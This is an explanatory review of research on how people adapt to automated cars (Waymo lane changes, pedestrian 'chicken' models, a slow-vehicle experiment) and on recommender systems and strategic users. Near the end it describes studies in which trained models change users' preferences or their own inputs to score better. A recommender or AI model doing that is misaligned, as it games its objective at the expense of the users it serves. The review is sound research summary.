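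Chung and colleagues analyzed 7,636 lane changes in the same Waymo data. An algorithm sorted drivers into two groups by features such as acceleration and how sharply they crossed into the lane, and the researchers labeled the gentler group "cooperative". By their counts, people who changed lanes ahead of a Waymo were cooperative in 61% of cases, compared with 57% ahead of another person. When a Waymo moved in ahead of them, people made room in 32% of cases, compared with 25% for a human driver. Taken at face value, drivers were a little more considerate toward the Waymo. This fits poorly with the shorter gaps that Alhuraish and colleagues found, but the two results can both be true because a driver can move over smoothly and still end up close.

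Chung and colleagues warn against taking their figures at face value and present the work as a demonstration of method, because the Waymo data contain inaccuracies. Some of the same researchers had examined the data in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025). That paper compares Waymo's data with separate recordings of automated cars in Phoenix at traffic lights, in car-following and in lane changes. It concludes that models built only on the Waymo data may underestimate how varied and risky real driving is. Waymo does not publish its method for processing the trajectories, gives no error margins, and cuts the trajectories into 20-second clips. These problems affect all the Waymo results above.

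### When people follow different vehicles

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator and varied the share of automated trucks in traffic from 20% to 80%. As the share rose, the proportion of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This drop does not necessarily mean that automated trucks make people more careful, because average following distances can change even if nobody drives differently.

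But drivers were also following trucks much more often, for 47.6% of their following time instead of 7.8%, and they kept longer gaps behind trucks whatever the mix. If $s$ is the share of following time spent behind trucks, and $c$ and $t$ are the shares of car-following and truck-following time with a short gap, then

$$\text{short-gap share} = (1-s)\,c + s\,t$$

On average, $c$ was 28.3% and $t$ was 13.2%. With both held fixed, the rise in $s$ alone lowers the total from about 27% to 21%, which accounts for six of the ten points. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the change in which vehicles people followed, because neither $c$ nor $t$ changed significantly. But both fell somewhat, and a small change in habits could account for the remaining four points.

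Every truck in the experiment was automated, so people may have kept back because of the automation or because the vehicle was 15 meters long. On real roads, people may not keep farther back from trucks, since earlier studies found them following light trucks and vans more closely than cars.

The same arithmetic could affect recordings of real traffic. If an automated car keeps strictly to the speed limit, impatient drivers overtake it, while patient drivers, who leave long gaps behind everybody, stay behind it. The recordings would then show unusually long gaps behind automated cars even if no driver had changed their behavior. In Maryland, drivers did move out of the lane beside the Cadillac more often when it was holding the exact limit.

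### Rear-end collisions

Jenness and colleagues mention early indications that other drivers run into the back of automated cars more often than into ordinary ones. One possible reason is that automated cars obey the law where people often do not. When a light turns yellow, a driver may begin to speed up, expecting the car ahead to continue through as most people would, but the automated car brakes. The driver's predictions come from ordinary traffic, as the car's did at the four-way stop.

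Such collisions should become rarer as people learn to expect automated cars to stop. But they could become more common if drivers come to trust the cars' smooth driving and follow too closely to react to a sudden stop. Crash counts alone are weak evidence for either effect, because cars that operate in dense city traffic will get hit from behind more often than the average car, whatever other drivers expect of them.

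### Why the findings conflict

One reason is that the automation was easier to notice in some studies than in others. The Dutch participants saw pictures of both versions of the Prius beforehand, and the Maryland signs were hard to miss. In recorded traffic, the researchers know which car is automated, but the driver behind it may not. If only half of the drivers notice and shorten their headway by 0.4 seconds, the average change in the recordings will be 0.2 seconds. But noticing may not be enough. Soni and colleagues cite a simulator study by Fuest and colleagues (2020) in which marking the automated cars did not change how people drove.

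Drivers' beliefs about the car then determine whether they leave it more room or less. The Dutch drivers were mostly scientists and engineers, and 12 of the 18 had a master's degree or a doctorate. A few sentences of praise were still enough to bring them closer to the car. Those who reported more trust in the "self-driving" Prius also accepted smaller gaps in front of it. Among the less aggressive drivers, though, the same was true of the ordinary Prius, so the link may partly reflect a general trust in other road users.

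Novelty probably explains much of the Maryland result, but experience does not change everyone's behavior in the same way. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed people in US cities where driverless cars already operate. The most common responses were being more cautious around the cars, letting them pass, and waving or gawking at them. People also described cutting the cars off, slowing them down and recklessly crossing in front of them. Interviews cannot measure how often any of this happens, but these make it unlikely that either caution or exploitation will simply replace the other as the cars become familiar.

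The effect of repeated exposure is the least certain. In the Dutch test, drivers who had followed the "self-driving" Prius before overtaking left less room after each successive encounter. This may reflect learning, but the last three encounters came after the text, and people also relax as they get used to an experiment. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, the average gap shrank by 0.13 seconds with each drive, regardless of how many trucks were automated. Few of these results therefore demonstrate lasting adaptation. They mostly show that drivers respond to a car they believe is automated, at least in the first few encounters.

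### Predicting drivers with a model of human traffic

This is enough to cause errors in a predictor trained on traffic among humans, and no single correction will fix them. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least two meters of extra space to allow for closer cut-ins. That might suit the drivers in their sample, but it would be wrong for the skeptics who hang back and for the high-speed followers who already leave more room. The extra space would also change the behavior that people are responding to, and more drivers may cut into the larger gap.

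A predictor can also be right on average and still be unsafe. Suppose people normally follow each other at two seconds, but behind an automated car half of them drop to 1.5 seconds and the other half move back to 2.5. A model that predicts two seconds has an average error of zero, but it misses every driver who is now too close. The Dutch and Chinese tests suggest that such a split is realistic, so the model needs to predict the whole spread of behavior. Chen and colleagues' data support this too, because stable differences between drivers explained more than half of the variation in how they followed.

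What a model can learn also depends on its inputs. A network that receives only positions and speeds can learn that people brake more gently behind a car that drives smoothly, since that car's movements are in the data, but it cannot learn that they pull out sooner in front of a car with a sensor on its roof. Adding an input that marks which vehicle is automated would help only with recordings made around automated cars, and even the pairs of human drivers in those recordings may not show how people drive when no automated car is nearby. In Alhuraish and colleagues' comparison, every such pair was within 75 meters of a Waymo.

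Companies could avoid part of the problem by making automated cars look ordinary. If Zhao and colleagues' result holds more widely, drivers who do not recognize an automated car will treat it much like any other car, and a model of human traffic will describe their behavior better. But the driver behind could no longer tell that the car ahead is one that stops for yellow lights.

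## Road users facing vehicles that always yield

A driver who recognizes an automated car may know little about how it behaves, but a road user who knows that it will always stop has a clear reason to go first. Millard-Ball (2018) argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around such cars, which will slow the cars down in cities.

Today pedestrians usually wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted and the person on foot has far more to lose in a collision. An automated car that obeys the law and brakes for everyone removes the doubt about whether it will stop. Stepping into the street may then be enough to make it slow down, as Millard-Ball explained in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016).

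### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

The argument is based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, a pedestrian and a car can each go or yield. In a simple version, a player who yields loses one second, a player who goes first loses no time, and a crash is as bad for each side as losing $C$ seconds.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
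|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | Each loses 1 second | Pedestrian loses 1 second |
| Pedestrian goes | Car loses 1 second | Each loses $C$ seconds |

If the car goes with probability $p$, the pedestrian loses an average of $pC$ seconds by going and always loses one second by yielding. The pedestrian should therefore go if $pC$ is less than 1 and yield if it is more.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own. Here there are three. The pedestrian can always go while the car always yields, or the reverse, or both can choose at random. In that last case, called the mixed equilibrium, going and yielding must cost the same on average, so $pC = 1$ and each side goes with probability

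$$p = \frac{1}{C}$$

With $C$ at 1,000, each side goes once in 1,000 encounters, and they crash once in a million. Both yield in 99.8% of encounters, and the game does not define what happens next.

A car that never goes has $p = 0$. The pedestrian then risks nothing by going, however bad a crash would be, so the best response is always to go.

Even slight doubt that a car will yield can make waiting the better choice. For a pedestrian who would give up a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid a crash, waiting one second is better if the chance that the car keeps going exceeds one in a million. Suppose that one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, and that pedestrians cannot tell which cars are automated. They should then keep waiting until 99% of cars are automated. The Drive points out that Millard-Ball's argument depends on people being able to identify the automated cars. Waymo's cars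 are easy to identify by their rooftop sensors.

Physics also limits what pedestrians can get away with. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, give the distance within which a vehicle cannot avoid a collision as

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ its reaction time, $\mu$ the friction between tires and road, and $g$ gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and friction of 0.7, a car needs about 21 meters to stop from 50 km/h and 7 meters from 25 km/h. A pedestrian who steps out closer than that is in danger even if the car brakes at once.

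### The freezing robot problem

A vehicle that yields to everyone may stop making progress. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. If a pedestrian reaches a crossing every four seconds and takes five seconds to clear the lane, a car that waits for each one never gets through. Freezing becomes more likely as people adapt, because those who used to wait for a gap in traffic now walk out as soon as they arrive.

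A car that must yield whenever people walk out in front of it will still wait, even if a more accurate model of human behavior lets it predict that they will walk out. To reduce the waiting, engineers would have to change the rule for when the car yields.

Camara and Fox propose a rule based on Sequential Chicken, a model that Fox and other colleagues introduced in 2018. The model replaces the single choice with a series of choices as the car and pedestrian approach. It divides their paths into squares, with the car $y$ squares and the pedestrian $x$ squares from the point where the paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same time between SLOW, which moves them one square and counts as yielding, and FAST, which moves them two. They crash if both are within a square of the crossing point at the same time. Otherwise, they lose only the time the trip takes.

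The value of a position is the pair of payoffs that the two sides can expect if both play as well as possible from there:

$$V_t(y,x) = \mathrm{Eq}\begin{pmatrix} V_{t+1}(y-1,\,x-1) & V_{t+1}(y-1,\,x-2) \\ V_{t+1}(y-2,\,x-1) & V_{t+1}(y-2,\,x-2) \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the car's choices, SLOW and then FAST, and the columns are the pedestrian's. Each entry is the value of the position those two moves lead to on the next turn, $t+1$. $\mathrm{Eq}$ stands for the equilibrium value of this one-turn game. A computer can solve the whole game because every approach ends in a crash or a safe passage, and the payoffs of those endings are known.

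Suppose both sides are ten squares away. If the car chooses FAST and the pedestrian SLOW, the car will be eight squares away and the pedestrian nine. This breaks the tie, so both move FAST from then on and the car passes first. While they remain tied, each side yields with a probability that starts low and rises toward one half as they get closer. Yielding early would waste time if the other side was about to give way.

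For example, suppose each side's chance of yielding is 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% over five turns. A pedestrian facing a car that keeps coming has an 85% chance of yielding at some point. The chance that neither side ever yields is about 2%, and shrinks with more turns.

That small remaining chance is a credible threat. Some pedestrians yield because they cannot be certain that the car will slow down, and the car gets through. But if a collision is the only harm the car can threaten, its engineers must program it to hit someone occasionally. Camara and Fox call this clearly undesirable and unethical, and they note that the law might treat such a death as premeditated.

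Camara and Fox suggest replacing the rare disaster with a milder penalty that happens more often. The car could drive uncomfortably close to people who push in front of it, or sound its horn. In the one-shot game, a fright that feels as bad as losing three seconds is enough to deter a pedestrian if it happens more than a third of the time. They say the legal status of deliberately inflicting even small harms on the public is unclear.

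### A test with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested Sequential Chicken with a small one-passenger vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle could not exceed 0.2 meters per second, far below walking pace. Participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly a third of their usual speed.

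Every half second, the vehicle used the model to choose between full and half speed, assuming a 100-second penalty for a crash. A researcher on board held down a handle and could stop the vehicle at once by letting go. The participants knew this and knew that an emergency stop would count as a failed crossing.

Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this is weak evidence of who would win on a street. The researcher started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian had won and further away after a pedestrian had lost, which produced more close contests but also pushed the result toward an even split.

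Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they approached, much as the model predicts. Soni and Fox then estimated the value, in seconds, that pedestrians placed on avoiding a crash, trying values of up to a million. Three seconds fitted the behavior best, though Soni and Fox had expected people to value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds.

They offer several explanations. A vehicle this slow would probably not hurt anyone, and participants knew the operator could step in. The model also counts a near miss as a crash if both sides are in the same square, so the three seconds may partly reflect discomfort at a vehicle coming too close.

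Earlier experiments support the idea that the estimate depends on how dangerous the encounter feels. When pairs of people walked toward each other in a laboratory, the crash cost was also about three seconds, according to Camara and Fox. In virtual reality, where a car could hit the participant, it was close to infinite. Soni and Fox describe their study as the first real-world validation of the virtual-reality results, but they found a far lower crash cost. Their estimate should not be used to program a car that drives at street speeds.

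The model also fits poorly within a meter of the crossing point, where it predicts that about half of pedestrians will yield, but nearly all yielded. Neither side could swerve, though people on a real street often do.

The researcher had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved all said afterward that they were deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the operator's protection. Millard-Ball predicted this behavior, but it happened in only three of 540 crossings. The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yields, so it cannot show whether Sequential Chicken would make such a vehicle less likely to freeze. The analysis also combines each participant's 20 crossings, so it does not show whether people grew bolder with practice.

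### How often people exploit driverless vehicles

Outside the laboratory, researchers have seen little deliberate exploitation. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and sent the apparently empty car around the Stanford campus. They filmed 67 people who encountered it at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. Of the 30 they interviewed, 87% believed the car was driving itself.

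Most people crossed normally. Two clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on a day when the driver was deliberately stopping late and then starting to move again. The researchers describe nobody taking advantage of the car, but people had little opportunity to. Pedestrians at the crosswalk already had the right of way, and most would have met the car only once. With 67 people, the researchers could also easily have missed something that one person in fifty does.

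Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues studied a longer deployment in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (2019). For several months, the European project CityMobil2 ran small driverless shuttles at 7 to 14 km/h through the busy town centers of Trikala, Greece, and La Rochelle, France. The researchers reviewed about 23 hours of video and sorted 516 interactions into five types.

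| What other road users did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed ahead of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 | 15 |
| "Tested" it | 3 | 2 |

Only five interactions, about 1%, involved someone testing the shuttle. Two men jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop, a teenage girl stuck out her leg, and two teenage boys ran back and forth ahead of it. In the fifth case, a man seemed to be communicating with the operator on board.

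Less obvious exploitation may be more common. The 186 cases of crossing ahead would include anyone who walked out at a normal pace because they expected the shuttle to stop. The video cannot show what those people were thinking, and the study did not compare the shuttles with ordinary minibuses on the same streets. Madigan and colleagues note that many people had probably encountered the shuttles only once or twice. Testing could fade as the novelty wears off, or people could become more willing to push ahead once they know the vehicle.

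Road users in this study sometimes assumed too much about the shuttles. It recorded 14 near misses, two of them at a crossing in Trikala where pedestrians evidently believed they had the right of way. The shuttle did not seem to come to a complete stop there. Soni and Fox cite the study, which Fox co-wrote, for the claim that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of a robot that always stops. The study does not show this, because it followed nobody over time.

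People can exploit a yielding car only if they recognize that it is yielding, and this may not be clear. In the virtual-reality test by Yang and colleagues, the always-yielding car slowed to a crawl but kept rolling toward the junction. Drivers hesitated more with it than with either of the other cars, and some said they could not tell whether it was waiting for them. The never-yielding car caused the most stress, but several drivers found it easy to tell what it would do.

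### Waymo's change of driving style

By late 2025, Waymo had made its cars in San Francisco more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told Bindley that this "was really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco". He said that Waymos will now cross a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck blocking the lane, as human drivers do. Ludwick did not say that people had been exploiting the cars, though Bindley compares them to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of.

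The evidence on how the cars behaved before and after the change is anecdotal. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown. One of her rides was stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. A participant in Yang's study recalled meeting Waymos at San Francisco junctions where both cars stopped and waited for up to 30 seconds. The one-shot game leaves this outcome, in which both sides yield, unresolved.

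Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown, although she says they sometimes pass very close to other cars. Sophia Yen, another resident, saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do that. In nearby San Bruno, police stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. Bindley told NPR that when a Waymo reaches a stop before another car, it is now more likely to go first than it used to be.

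InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a TikTok video in which Riley Rojas says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it is their turn, because she knows they will stop. Her account fits the short gaps drivers leave when cutting in ahead of Waymos. But the article also quotes Austin Reddit users who say the cars have become more aggressive. If they are right, Rojas may be relying on how the cars used to behave.

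Stories like these cannot show how common either experience is, and people are more likely to share stories about surprising behavior. Crash records are more systematic. In September 2026, Waymo published figures covering more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. Compared with its benchmarks for human drivers, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury. That implies its cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

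These totals combine driving before and after the change in style, so they do not isolate its effect. But the reduction in injury crashes was also 82% after Waymo's first 170 million miles, so the next 100 million cannot have been much worse on average. The reduction in serious crashes rose from the 91% Bindley reported in December 2025 to 94% in the figures Waymo (2026) published in June, and then to 95%.

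The comparison comes from the company, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Injury figures also leave out encounters like Marc Schreiber's in the crosswalk, where the car only startled him.

The figures give pedestrians no reason to think that a Waymo will hit them if they step out, so its new style differs from the threat in Sequential Chicken. The cars can go first more often when both sides are waiting, but a pedestrian who is confident that the car will brake can still go first. Nobody has published counts of how people in San Francisco crossed in front of Waymos before and after the change, so it is unknown whether they have worked this out.

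### Whether yielding is a flaw

Constant yielding is a problem for passengers and for companies that run automated cars. Millard-Ball compared the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). Yielding also delays people in the vehicles behind, including those on buses. Millard-Ball also suggested that automated cars could exploit each other by cutting in whenever they can predict that the other car will brake.

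Pedestrians mostly benefit from vehicles that always yield. Madigan and colleagues cite a 1998 Swedish study in which drivers gave way at a zebra crossing in only 5% of cases where a pedestrian was present. A car that always stops at such a crossing gives pedestrians the priority they already have by law. Millard-Ball imagined children playing basketball on residential streets, and more people walking and cycling because it had become the faster way to travel.

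Camara and Fox point out that in Sequential Chicken, the side with more to lose from a crash yields more often, which gives drivers a selfish reason to buy heavier vehicles. A car programmed on the same principle would take priority from pedestrians because they are easier to hurt. This is the strongest argument against using threats to keep cars moving.

The case for assertiveness is stronger where nobody has clear priority, as in the middle of a block or in a tie at a four-way stop. If one side always gives way there, the other has no reason to take turns. People need to believe that the car will sometimes go first, though it doesn't have to threaten to hit anyone. A model of human behavior trained on crossings in front of a car that always yields would poorly predict how people respond once the car sometimes goes first.

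City governments could also act without changing the cars. Millard-Ball wrote that they could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and fining jaywalkers, or turn central streets over to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another of his scenarios, in which people keep driving themselves because they find automated cars too slow. They would get through the city faster because pedestrians could not be sure that a human driver would stop.

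## Recommender systems and users who steer them

A pedestrian who steps out in front of an automated car benefits at once by crossing sooner. On a music or video platform, people can also act for a later benefit, because the system uses what they do now to choose what they see next. The system also affects what people do, since they can only react to what it shows them.

### How a recommender learns

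*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms fills its feed. When someone swipes for more, the system narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. It predicts how long this person would watch each one and whether they would like or share it, combines the predictions into a score, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. The predictions depend partly on an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the person's tastes, inferred from past behavior. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, so the system has plenty of new behavior to learn from.

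The embedding is part of the system's model of the user. Learning it from behavior usually means assuming that a person's reaction to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption exogeneity. For example, if someone skips a song, the system takes this as a sign that they don't want to hear it.

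### Naive and strategic users

Suppose that a listener likes a song but skips it anyway, because she expects that playing it would bring her dozens of similar ones. Cen and colleagues describe her with a model in which the platform recommends an item $Z_t$ at each step $t$, the user responds with a behavior $B_t$, and $U(Z_t, B_t)$ is how much she gets out of it. A naive user picks whatever is best right now:

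$$\pi^{\text{naive}}(Z_t) = \arg\max_{B}\; U(Z_t, B)$$

A strategic user has a belief $\mathcal{A}$ about how the algorithm turns past behavior into new recommendations. She chooses the policy, or rule for responding to items, that she expects to give the highest total over all $T$ steps:

$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right]$$

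Say the song is worth 1 to the listener if she plays it and 0 if she skips it. She believes that playing it will make the next ten songs near copies, worth 0.5 each, and that skipping it will bring a mix of songs worth 0.7 each. Playing gives her 6 in total and skipping gives her 7, so she skips. If she expected to hear fewer than five more songs, playing it would be better. With $T = 1$ there are no later songs to influence, so the two policies are the same.

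The user's belief about the algorithm doesn't have to be correct. The model also covers behavior that isn't deceptive. Pressing "like" doesn't make a song sound better, so a purely naive user has no reason to press it, and much ordinary use of the button is strategic in this sense. Unlike a loan applicant who games a credit score to get approved whether or not they deserve it, a listener often wants the algorithm to infer her tastes correctly. An earlier theoretical paper, *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), found that strategic behavior can help a platform when its interests match the user's, but can also mislead it by distorting the data it collects.

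### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues tested whether people behave this way with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random whatever the person did, so differences between the groups had to come from what they had read about the study.

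At the start, half the participants read that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no details about the algorithm and asked them to behave as they would on a service like Spotify.

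People who read that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who read that listening time mattered. (The paper's summary puts the ratio at 1.9, though these averages give 1.8.) People who got no details were in between, about three songs from either group. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who did not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more feedback.

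Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, a problem called experimenter demand. Cen and colleagues reply that each person read only one account of the study's purpose and was unlikely to guess what the other group had read. The promise of recommendations still changed all five of their measures, including clicks on the pause and rewind controls, which the instructions never mentioned. Cen and colleagues also point out that people who read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions did not mention those buttons. This drop is weaker evidence against experimenter demand, because someone who concentrates on what the experimenter mentioned will probably do less of everything else.

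Participants who would receive no recommendations responded to the descriptions of the algorithm about as much as those who would, perhaps out of habit or because they wanted to help the researchers. Cen and colleagues had expected the descriptions to matter more to people who would receive recommendations, because only they could benefit from adjusting to the algorithm. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategization than the effect of the descriptions, and the ratio of 1.9 may partly measure cooperativeness.

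Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behavior on their own platforms, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the question itself gave examples of strategic behavior. Still, the answers are specific enough to be believable. One person wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Another leaves videos playing on YouTube and walks out of the room so that the algorithm can't learn their tastes.

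Some people also try to steer what others see. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's feeds. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that strategic behavior by users would be "relatively limited", since most people simply choose what they like best. Both could be right if many people steer but few do so often. Nobody has measured what share of the clicks on a large platform are strategic, which determines how misleading the platform's data are.

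### Training on choices the system shaped

People choose from what a recommender shows them, so its data would reflect its recommendations as well as their tastes even if every user were naive. Researchers worked out the main ideas about this second feedback loop in simulations between 2017 and 2022.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt named this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). It occurs when a platform models its users' behavior without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. In the paper's simulation, 100 users had fixed tastes and knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but favored items near the top of the list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if she expected to enjoy it more than six times as much.

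The simulation compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on all past behavior. After a single training, users with similar profiles chose slightly more of the same items than they would have with perfect recommendations, and the difference soon faded. With repeated retraining the overlap kept growing, but people did not enjoy their choices correspondingly more. The users who got the least enjoyment were generally those whose choices had converged the most. Since no one's taste could change in this simulation, it shows that behavior can narrow while tastes stay the same. (Whether repeated retraining eventually settles down is a separate question.)

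Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change as well. They use "filter bubble" for a system's selection of limited content and "echo chamber" for a change in a person's interest through repeated exposure. In their simulation, a person's interest in an item $a$ is a number $\mu$, and the chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. Each time the system shows the item, interest changes by a small fixed amount:

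$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \mu_t(a) \pm \delta(a)$$

The sign is plus after a click and minus otherwise. Someone who starts out indifferent clicks half the time at first. With $\delta = 0.01$, once their clicks outnumber their non-clicks by 200, $\mu$ is 2 and they click 88% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each showing a user five items at a time from a pool of 100. With four of them, the items shown and the items the user liked most soon narrowed to the same five. The fifth, which chose at random, also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly. Better predictions did not prevent the narrowing, since a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly changed them faster than two that had to learn them. The best remedies were to keep recommending some items at random and to keep adding new ones. The study assumed rather than showed that exposure reinforces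 interest, so its results apply only to people whose interests work this way. Jiang and colleagues note that interests are not directly observable.

### Incentives to change the user

A recommender that is judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads to this kind of change. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. They call the incentive to do so hidden if a model behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

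In one of their tests, a model guesses two random quantities that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, so a model can accept a worse score now to make later guesses easier. Models trained in the ordinary way, to reduce their current error, almost never did this.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Selection favored models that had made their own later rounds easier, because they scored better, and large groups of models often failed the test even though the stated goal was the same. In a simulated news service where reading about a topic always increased interest in it, selection raised accuracy and also made readers' interests change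 faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove models' incentive to change their environment for their own later benefit. They rotated the models among separate copies of the environment, so that each model's changes benefited the next one to arrive. This mostly worked in simple tests but not in a news simulation. A developer who relies on a recommender being short-sighted therefore has to check every part of the training process, including the step that chooses which version to keep.

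In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting induced preference shifts, the changes a recommender causes in people's preferences, before the system goes into use. They trained a neural network on records of what people saw and chose. The network infers each person's changing preferences from those choices, given an assumed rule for how people choose. The researchers then simulated how the same people's preferences would change under a new recommender.

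They also needed a way to say which shifts are unwanted. Their answer is to compare the shifts with two reference points, the person's initial preferences and the preferences they would develop with a random feed. If $x_t$ is the item the person chooses and $u_t$ their preferences at that time, engagement is the product $x_t \cdot u_t$. The penalized recommender maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left( x_t\cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t\cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}} \right)\right]$$

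where $u_0$ is the initial preferences, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is the preferences under a random feed, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. The added terms are large only if the chosen items would also have appealed to the person as they were, and to the person they would have become without targeted recommendations.

| Recommender, trained to maximize | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
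|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving people toward preferences that were easier to satisfy, and its recommendations would have been worthless to them by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would notice it.

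The researchers computed these results from the simulated users' true preferences. When they used the learned network's estimates instead, the penalized recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one, but the unpenalized one's score was about twice what it should have been. They had also designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating users. The assumed choice rule is also a problem for real users, because it treats each choice as an expression of current preferences. If a listener starts skipping songs she likes to get more variety, the network will treat the skips as a change in her taste.

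### Evidence from real platforms

The experiment by Luo and colleagues provides some of the strongest field evidence that a small change in what people see can have lasting effects. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For each person in a randomly chosen group, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in that person's feed. Among 100,000 people from this group, about 18% received a reminder, compared with 2% of 100,000 others.

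The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues believe the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. Their reactions to the reminders provided the missing evidence, and the system changed their feeds.

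Changes in the feed support this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the other group's feeds, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. These are relative changes, so gaming went from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos tended to gain the most. But celebrity videos gained only 0.6%, which would be surprising if the system had inferred a new interest in celebrities. People may also watch different things at 3 a.m. than at noon, so a new habit of staying up could change the mix on its own.

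To separate the system's part from the users' part, Luo and colleagues write

$$\text{played} = \text{recommended} \times \text{conversion rate}$$

where the conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that people played. The conversion rate rose in almost every category. A better-matched feed would have this effect, but so would viewers who had become keener on watching. The random assignment establishes that the campaign caused the lasting increase, but it leaves open how much of the increase came from the system's learning and how much from people's habits.

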